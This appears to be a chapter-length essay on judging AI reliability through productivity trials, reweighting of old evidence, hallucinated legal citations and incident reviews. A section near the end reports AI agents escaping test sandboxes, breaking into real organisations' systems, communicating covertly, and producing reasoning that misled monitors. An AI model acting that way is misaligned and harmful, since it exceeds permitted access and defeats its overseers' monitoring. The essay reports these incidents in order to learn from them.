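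This is a particular danger when the checker is another AI system. Step 3.5 Flash got the hardest film question wrong, about the vehicle a character drives, and so did all three stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they learned from similar text and the detail is missing from all of it.

When nobody can find the right answer in time, a user can test the system on similar questions whose answers she can check. Before trusting a chatbot about an obscure film, she could ask it for 20 small visual details from equally obscure films that she can watch. If it gets 15 wrong, she has good reason to answer "I don't know" to the question she can't check, however sure the chatbot sounds.

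## Measuring whether an AI tool helps, and measuring again when it changes

A user can know how often an AI tool is right and still not know whether it helps her. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug with a coding assistant in 90 minutes. To tell whether the assistant saved time, she would need to know the counterfactual, which is how long the same bug would have taken her without it. She can't find out by fixing the bug again, because she now knows the solution, so she has to estimate that time.

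### A trial in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the evaluation group METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

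The trial measured the change in the time a task took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI, and after months of work they still believed they had been faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), so its size is very uncertain. A 19% increase in time means a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks in a week, because 1/1.19 is 0.84.

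The forecasts also made the result more accurate. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, but the coin flips had by chance assigned slightly harder tasks to AI. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because the developers had estimated each task's difficulty before the coin flip.

### Why doing the work did not correct the belief

These developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They found out how long every task took, but they couldn't tell from any single task what difference AI had made.

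Each developer did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and could have compared the two groups from memory, but such a comparison is very noisy. Suppose two-thirds of a developer's tasks take between half and twice her typical time. With eight tasks in one group and seven in the other, chance alone could easily make one group look 40% slower, so she would be unlikely to notice a real difference of 19%.

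Noise explains why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they were so sure they had saved time. It may have been because work with AI can be easier. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. One said that the work "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor. A developer may reasonably prefer easier work to faster work, but she should know that she is making that choice.

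The mistaken belief may also have caused some of the slowdown, since the developers were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with it before undoing all the changes and writing the code himself. Practice made no clear difference over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Beyond 50 hours there were signs that the tool saved time, but too few tasks to be confident.

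Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programmers. The developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well, and several found it useful for unfamiliar ones. Some also said they overused AI because they were in an experiment. The trial is now a historical result about early-2025 tools, but its finding about self-assessment doesn't depend on the tools being bad, because the developers would have had the same difficulty noticing if AI had really saved them 40% of their time.

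### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It described the results in February 2026. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data unreliable for estimating how much AI now helps.

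For the returning developers, the estimated change in time was −18%, with an interval of −38% to +9%. For the new ones it was −4%, with an interval of −15% to +9%. The minus sign in METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took less time, not that developers slowed down. Both intervals include zero, so either result is consistent with no change, and it would be a mistake to treat the saving as established. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains of posts that announce an 18% productivity boost.

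METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

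In a hypothetical experiment, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would shorten six of them by 5% and the other four by 60%, saving her 27% of her time overall. If she leaves those four out because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the experiment will measure a saving of only 5%.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. They were wrong about its average effect in the first trial, so AI may have saved less time than they thought on some of the tasks they held back. METR also relies on conversations with participants when it says that developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025. It considers its trial data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

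AI agents also make time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while she waits, so it is unclear how many hours count toward each. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the two groups of tasks weren't always quite comparable.

### What workers say about their own gains

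Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who would never give up AI, but they rely on people's estimates of how they would have done without it, which they can't observe. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

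AI can make a task much faster without adding much value, because it changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days. If she wouldn't have built the display without AI, and nobody much needs it, she has gained very little.

METR has several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected a common error or overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed, on two questions, at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see public results for only two of them, and both appeared to have exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

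The respondents also looked back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and their median estimate of their gain in value at that time was 1.3 times. This doesn't contradict the trial, because they were mostly different people doing different work, but none of them had measured their gain.

The gap is wider still at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence. Staff had answered quick polls on a chat system, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

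Research on programming more generally shows the same pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that reported benefits were more consistently positive when based on people's perceptions than when based on objective measures.

### Choosing what to measure

Objective measures can also mislead if they cover only the early stages of the work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. After the companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but there was no statistically significant change in how quickly they completed tasks in their project-tracking systems. The time between submitting a change and adding it to the product rose by 49%, as reviewers asked for corrections more often. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar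 difference between the amount of code developers write with AI and the amount of software they release.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive made it unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used this interruption to test the model. Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study measured the share of proposed code changes that were added to a project within a week.

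Access to Fable 5 raised this share by only 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, after which the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

But this measure had almost no room to improve, because Fable 5's future users already got 93% of their changes accepted within a week before its release. In a sample of 2,019 changes, people had accepted 95% of their own, so acceptance was rarely an independent judgement of quality. The number of accepted changes per week is a better measure because it has no fixed maximum. In the week after an upgrade, both those who switched and those who didn't proposed fewer changes than in the week before. Those who switched got 2.4% more changes accepted than those who didn't, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. This makes a very large immediate gain unlikely for the average user, though Hua counted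 only the first week after each upgrade.

A small METR experiment gives a much more favourable picture of Fable 5. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and spent up to eight hours making the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People had less reason to refuse to take part because everyone had AI, and nobody could hold back a task because everyone was given the same one. But this was a pilot with one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note.

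The two results are compatible. Fable 5 may be much better at speeding up a program while adding little to the number of routine changes a developer finishes in a week. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier disagreements have a similar explanation, with AI saving time on new code but saving less, or even slowing work, on mature projects. They say no study they reviewed was designed to test this.

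### Running a test at work

A team can run its own trial without special software.

1. List the tasks before deciding which will use AI. Include the ones that people would hate to do without it.
2. Write down how long each task would take without AI, and how much time people expect AI to save overall.
3. Put tasks of similar length in pairs, and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair gets AI.
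4. Decide what counts as finished, for example a report that a manager has approved. Count the time people spend writing prompts, checking and making corrections. If possible, ask someone who doesn't know which tasks used AI to judge the quality.
5. Compare the two groups, then compare the result with the forecast.
6. Repeat the test when the tool or the work changes substantially.

The tasks without AI are essential even if the forecasts seem good. Suppose an analyst expects six reports to take 20 hours in total without AI, and they take 22 hours with it. She might conclude that AI slowed her down by 10%. But another six reports, which she also expected to take 20 hours, took 25 hours without AI. She always underestimates her reports, and AI probably saved her some time:

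22/25 − 1 = −12%

Twelve reports are too few to be sure. If about two-thirds of her reports take between 0.67 and 1.5 times as long as she forecasts, the 95% range for the change in time runs from roughly a 44% decrease to a 38% increase. She would need about 100 tasks to have a good chance of detecting a 20% saving, but only about 15 if AI halved the time. One person can therefore detect a large effect alone, but a team will usually need to combine its results to detect a modest one.

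If people refuse to do any task without AI, the team can compare two AI tools instead, as METR's pilot did. That will show which tool is better, but not whether either is worth having.

### When a correct lesson expires

Even a careful test describes only the version tested. Michels and colleagues found that, since June 2024, no coding model had remained the usual choice for more than about six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves in March 2026, and 46% in October. A researcher who stopped giving agents such tasks in March had a good reason, but it was out of date by October, and she wouldn't have noticed because she was no longer giving them the work.

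Suppose an office has checked 100 answers from an AI system and 60 were right. The supplier then replaces the model, and 19 of the next 20 answers are right. The office can count each old case as a fraction, w, of a new one:

estimate = (w × old right + new right) / (w × old cases + new cases)

| Weight of old cases | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pool everything) | (60 + 19) / (100 + 20) | 65.8% |
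| 1/5 | (12 + 19) / (20 + 20) | 77.5% |
| 0 (new cases only) | 19 / 20 | 95% |

Pooling the 100 old cases with the 20 new ones gives the old version five times as much influence as the new one, just because the office used it longer. Ignoring the old cases leaves only 20, and the 95% range for the new version's true accuracy is then wide, from 76% to 99%. Giving each old case a weight of one-fifth makes the 100 old cases count as much as the 20 new ones.

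The choice of weight changes the answer by almost 30 percentage points, so the office should choose it before seeing the new results. Otherwise people will want to discard or keep the old answers depending on whether they like or dislike the tool. The starting weight should depend on what changed. A new button on the screen is no reason to discount old answers, but a new model is a good reason to give them little or no weight.

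The office can then use the new results to check whether that weight was sensible. If the system were still right 60% of the time, it would get 19 or more out of 20 about once in 1,900 tries. The old record clearly no longer describes the system, and the office should reduce the weight it gives that record to nearly zero. The 77.5% estimate is too low to be a best guess, though an office that can tolerate few errors might use it for planning until it has checked more answers. If the new version had got 14 right, the office would have much less reason to discard the old cases, because a system with 60% accuracy does at least that well about one time in four.

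This comparison assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. After an upgrade, people may try the system on different work, or the 20 new questions may happen to be easy. The office can guard against this by giving the new version some of the old questions. It can't reuse tasks to measure time saved, because staff will be faster at a task they have already done.

After several upgrades, the office can use its own history to choose how much weight to give old records. For each past upgrade, it can calculate the predictions it would have made for the next 20 answers using different weights, and see which weight produced the best Brier scores. If old records have usually been misleading, the best weight will be close to zero.

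The simple learning rule introduced at the start also gives old results less weight, but gradually, one case at a time. That suits a system that changes slowly. A new model can change the system in a day, so it makes more sense to discount the old cases once, when the model arrives, and then count all the new ones equally.

### From one task to another

People also have to decide how far a result on one task applies to another. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Both kinds of task concern the same process, so a user could easily expect similar results.

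Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants predicted how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their prediction. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

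For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's prediction of how it would do on the other. When people did change their prediction, they followed patterns that a computer program could partly learn to predict. For example, someone who sees a model answer a university physics question correctly may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but learn nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. That inference would be sensible about a person, but it can fail with a language model.

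Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. A user who tries both may give the first model only arithmetic and the second model all three subjects. If there are 100 questions in each subject, the first model gets all 100 of its questions right. The second gets 200 right and 100 wrong, although it can answer everything the first one can.

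Which model serves the user better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one takes away c, the first model is worth 100 and the second is worth 200 − 100c. The second is better only when c is less than 1.

Vafa and colleagues then used their predictions of people's beliefs to estimate how well real models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the largest, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes had serious consequences, because a few good answers made people too confident about what else the models could do. The choices were predicted, not observed, and the models are now old. But people can become overconfident in a good model too, so newer models may have the same problem.

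The weighting formula can also help with a new task. Suppose the lawyer's system, which was right on 38 of 40 contract summaries, now has to summarise medical reports. The tasks look alike, but she has no evidence that the system fails at them for the same reasons, so she gives the old cases a weight of one-tenth. She checks ten medical summaries and six are right:

(3.8 + 6) / (4 + 10) = 70%

If she had given the contracts full weight, her estimate would have been 88%, and she might have stopped checking.

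## Learning from failures that others can see

The lawyer learned about her AI system by checking its work herself. She could also learn from other people's mistakes, without harming her clients. Lawyers have had a famous example since 2023.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such incidents, records that the lawyers stood by the decisions when the other side and the court questioned them. They submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

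The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread widely and "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, he called this naive (Willison, 2025). But it was a reasonable guess, since the story was embarrassing and easy to understand, and lawyers could avoid the mistake by looking up each case before citing it.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, tracks cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings. He had found 99 by May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*). By early April 2026 he had more than 1,200 and said the rate was still increasing (KIOS, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*). The total was 1,600 in June (The Straits Times, 2026, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*). The latest figure, from 23 November, is 2,334 (Robert,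 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Robert also reports the first signs of a decline. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

Some of this decline may come from delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, 1,406 of the 2,334 cases date from before April 2026. But in early April Charlotin had found only a little over 1,200, so he must have found up to 200 of them later. The counts for recent months will probably grow too. The rapid increase of 2025 seems to be over, but the decline could be much smaller than it looks.

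### What getting caught costs

Many of the fines that reach the news are a few thousand dollars. KIOS reports that lawyers for Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow, had to pay $3,000 each. In Mississippi, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district's courts for two years. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, the largest penalty KIOS mentions and possibly a record at the time.

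Other courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), which draws on a company's analysis of Charlotin's data, puts total recorded US fines at a little over $1.15 million. Even if all those fines came from the 1,100 US cases recorded from January 2025 to June 2026, they would average only about $1,050 per case.

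Small or uncertain penalties may explain some careless filings without any overconfidence. Suppose a lawyer would need two hours, worth $600, to look up every citation in a brief. She thinks there is a 10% chance that one is invented and a 50% chance that the court would notice, and she expects a fine of $5,000:

expected fine = 0.10 × 0.50 × $5,000 = $250

If she cared only about money, she could know exactly how unreliable the tool was and still not check. With a fine of $109,700, the expected cost would be $5,485, and she would check every citation without having changed her mind about the tool. (Lawyers have other reasons to check, of course. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times carried, that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such an error, even if the client wins.)

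### People who never heard the warning

Most of the people in these cases had no lawyer. Legal Reader puts the share at 60% in the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected UK entries as involving people who represented themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms.

Someone who goes to court once without a lawyer, over a debt or a divorce, has probably never heard of *Mata v. Avianca* and has no earlier penalty to learn from. What she learns from her own case comes too late to help her in it. As more people like her use chatbots, the number of filings with made-up citations can rise even if every lawyer has learned to check citations.

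Not every lawyer has learned from other lawyers' public mistakes with AI. Hiltzik reports that some 30 of the cases known by May 2025 involved lawyers' errors that were discovered or filed that year. One firm in trouble that spring was Latham & Watkins, which was defending Anthropic in a copyright case. It used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to help prepare an expert's statement, and Claude gave the wrong title and authors for a cited paper. The firm called this an honest mistake.

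Lee warns that his percentages don't show which group makes errors more often. To compare them, he would need to know how many lawyers and how many unrepresented people used AI.

### A warning inside the office

In a Louisiana injury case, a lawyer used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. According to The Straits Times, the judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

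This lawyer had seen the tool fail on his own brief before it could do any harm, so he didn't need to learn from someone else's disaster. He seems to have concluded that the draft was faulty but not that the tool was unreliable, since he then trusted it to fix its errors. Grossman and Owens's participants made a similar mistake with their quiz feedback.

In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, a lawyer submitted 23 fake citations, many of them after he had been alerted to the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that he told the court 90% of his citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the invented material. If each citation has an independent 90% chance of being real, a brief with 30 of them has about a 4% chance of containing no fakes.

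People can experience a failure themselves or read about someone else's and still not learn from it, because they don't see that it applies to their next piece of work. A reader of the *Mata* story, for example, can easily decide that the lawyers were foolish and that she would have noticed the error.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The number of decisions depends on three things:

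recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that courts catch and write about

Invented figures for two years show how the count can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with invented material | 5% | 2% |
| Share that courts catch and write about | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 400 |

The count quadruples even though people have become much more careful. It could also fall while people became less careful, if judges got tired of writing about the problem.

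Nobody knows the true value of any of the three numbers. Charlotin told Hiltzik that he "can only cover cases where people got caught". Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases then on his list as a tiny fraction of American litigation, but adds that invented law is dangerous because of the cases courts miss.

Medical research offers a better measurement. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers. The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references, counting a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four large databases. The rate was about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026.

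The audit covered all the papers in an open archive, so growth in the number of papers can't explain the increase. But the audit doesn't give an error rate for AI, because nobody knows which authors used AI, and the researchers don't rule out other causes, such as companies that mass-produce fake papers. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, so they probably hadn't corrected most of the authors.

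Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, began it after an AI app inserted a fake reference into one of his own papers. The reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. Topaz, who had studied AI for 15 years, told CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that he was "mortified". Unlike the Louisiana lawyer, he responded to the error by looking for others.

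### Better tools or better judgement

Charlotin mostly credits the recent decline in court cases to better AI models. That is plausible, since UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports on an analysis, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that new models almost never invent academic sources. But when Lee wrote about his first UK case in February 2025, he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and he says he was proved wrong.

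The decline doesn't show that people have learned anything if better models caused it. Suppose a lawyer is 99% sure of every citation her chatbot gives her. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, she is overconfident by nine percentage points. If it improves to 99%, she becomes calibrated without changing her belief.

She may also have learned too narrow a lesson. Of the 3,609 errors in the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescriptions of real cases and 20% false quotations. Looking up whether a case exists catches only the invented ones, so she has to read the case to catch the other errors. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a similar warning from a legal scholar whose research also found fewer cases in the second and third quarters of 2026. Subtler errors are harder for courts to notice, so a shift towards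 them would also lower the count.

### Test environments at OpenAI

AI developers had their own public failure in July 2026. They test how well their models can attack computer systems, and they run these tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models away from real systems. In an OpenAI test, models got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

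According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested this sandbox and thought it was secure. Much depended on the sandbox because the tests inside it ran without many of the safeguards the company applies to its public products. OpenAI's automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which covered much of its other work, did not cover these tests either.

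In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant it was. Staff made repairs and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had internet access again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed and failed to act on several such warning signs. The tests continued despite them, as shuttle flights had continued despite the near misses before *Challenger*.

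Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining part of the incident for METR, with help from another research group, Redwood Research. They report their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised communication. All of them were supposed to be working separately.

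OpenAI paused one type of training for its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

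OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well on an incident that looks different.

### What Anthropic learned from OpenAI

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. It added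 that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In this case, one organisation's failure quickly corrected another's beliefs. It helped that Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests and could search them for failures that had already happened. A lawyer who reads about *Mata v. Avianca* can do the same by looking up every citation in her last 20 briefs. She would then have results from her own work, including the number of citations she had checked, and would find it harder to believe that such failures happen only to other people.

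Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the three July incidents, someone had misconfigured it and left internet access open. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Before resuming testing, it added live monitoring that can block a model's action. It also asked its partners to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

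In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which showed that this correction had been incomplete. The incident had happened in January, before the other three. Anthropic's July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A method with a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like.

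The company also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to attack real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. It had based this on the models' written reasoning, but after further experiments it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Closing off the internet would be enough to fix a bad setting, but not if the models would behave the same way wherever another barrier failed.

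Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe, so the company built new tests. In a simulated version of one incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is rightly cautious about what this implies for real systems, because a simulated test has the same weakness as Yue's toy inbox.

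### Questions for reviewing an incident

A review can help people who had no part in a failure if it covers more than the immediate fault. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should find out about an AI incident, including which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies would reliably address the cause.

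1. **What did people believe beforehand, and how strongly?** The reviewer should look for the answer in test plans, messages and forecasts written before the incident, because hindsight changes what people remember. If nobody wrote down a probability, the review should record that too. Surprise is also worth writing down early. One of the investigators at OpenAI did this in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published the same week as the investigation's report.

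2. **What evidence did people see and discount?** At OpenAI, it included the observations from late May. At Anthropic, human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. To judge such decisions fairly, a review also has to count the warnings that people were right to dismiss. If 99 of the last 100 were false alarms, the staff probably need a better alarm. If half were real, the staff were overconfident.

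3. **Which other beliefs rest on the same assumption?** The Louisiana lawyer had reason to doubt every quotation in his brief, not just the ones his clerk had caught, and every earlier brief he had written in the same way. The same outside partner had built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents, so one failure was a reason to re-examine everything else that partner had built. Anthropic's trust in its models' stated reasons also supported more than one conclusion. When it tested a set of monitors that read those reasons, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

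4. **What result would show that the remedy has failed?** People should answer this before they restart, and say who will look for that result and for how long. OpenAI's staff repaired the affected system in early July and resumed testing. Had they written down that any new internet access would mean the repair had failed, and had someone been watching for it, they could have stopped the tests on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

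## Deciding when waiting for failure is too costly

OpenAI and Anthropic were able to improve their tests after the break-ins of 2026 because the damage was limited and both companies were still there to learn from it. Other failures could do harm that far outweighs what people learn from them, or leave nobody to learn. In those cases, people have to correct their overconfidence before anything goes wrong, but they disagree about which technologies call for this.

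### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) against "trial without error", the idea that nobody should introduce a technology until the problems it will cause are solved. People discover many of those problems only by using the technology, so a rule that forbids error also stops them from finding out how to make it safer. He thought it was usually better to accept small dangers, learn from them and be ready to recover, which he called resilience.

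He also argued that refusing one risk often means accepting another. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, gives his example of a ban on a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. Manufacturers may replace the chemical with one that nobody knows much about. Similarly, if an office bans an AI tool with a known error rate, its staff may use unapproved chatbots on their phones.

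OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies similar reasoning to AI. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and it says this was why it initially held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which shows developers how to make the next one safer. It therefore releases models in stages and studies how people use them. (The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages too, in four sizes over about nine months.)

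Experience supports part of this argument. After giving outside developers access to its models in 2020, OpenAI found that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. In 2026 it let some employees use a model that can work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company withdrew access, built new tests based on the misbehavior, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

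But releasing a model in stages can't prevent harm that occurs before the first stage. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's account favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*'s launch faced much the same burden of proof. OpenAI does accept that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, and says it might then limit the model to trusted users or release tools the AI had built instead of the AI itself.

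### When there may be no second attempt

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people learned to cope with danger by living through disasters such as car accidents, epidemics and world wars. These disasters left survivors who could do better next time. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People can't wait for such a disaster and then improve their methods, so they have to prevent the first one.

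The sociologist Steve Fuller disagrees. In an essay on the website of IEET, a think tank concerned with new technology, he writes that humans lack the power to build a weapon that could kill everyone, but are strong enough to recover from errors made in the normal advance of science. He also complains on the site that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and overlooks the opportunities it opens up. Humanity's recovery from all its past errors is weak evidence for Fuller's view, because nobody would be here to discuss the matter if humanity hadn't recovered.

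Wildavsky was closer to Bostrom than his general argument suggests, because he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

Wildavsky did not think that one serious accident showed that a technology was too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, he argued in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) that the accident did not refute him, because it showed that risk is part of life. The accident killed nobody at the time, and the nuclear industry improved its training afterwards, which fits his argument. But Three Mile Island doesn't show what to do about a technology whose first serious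 accident might be much worse.

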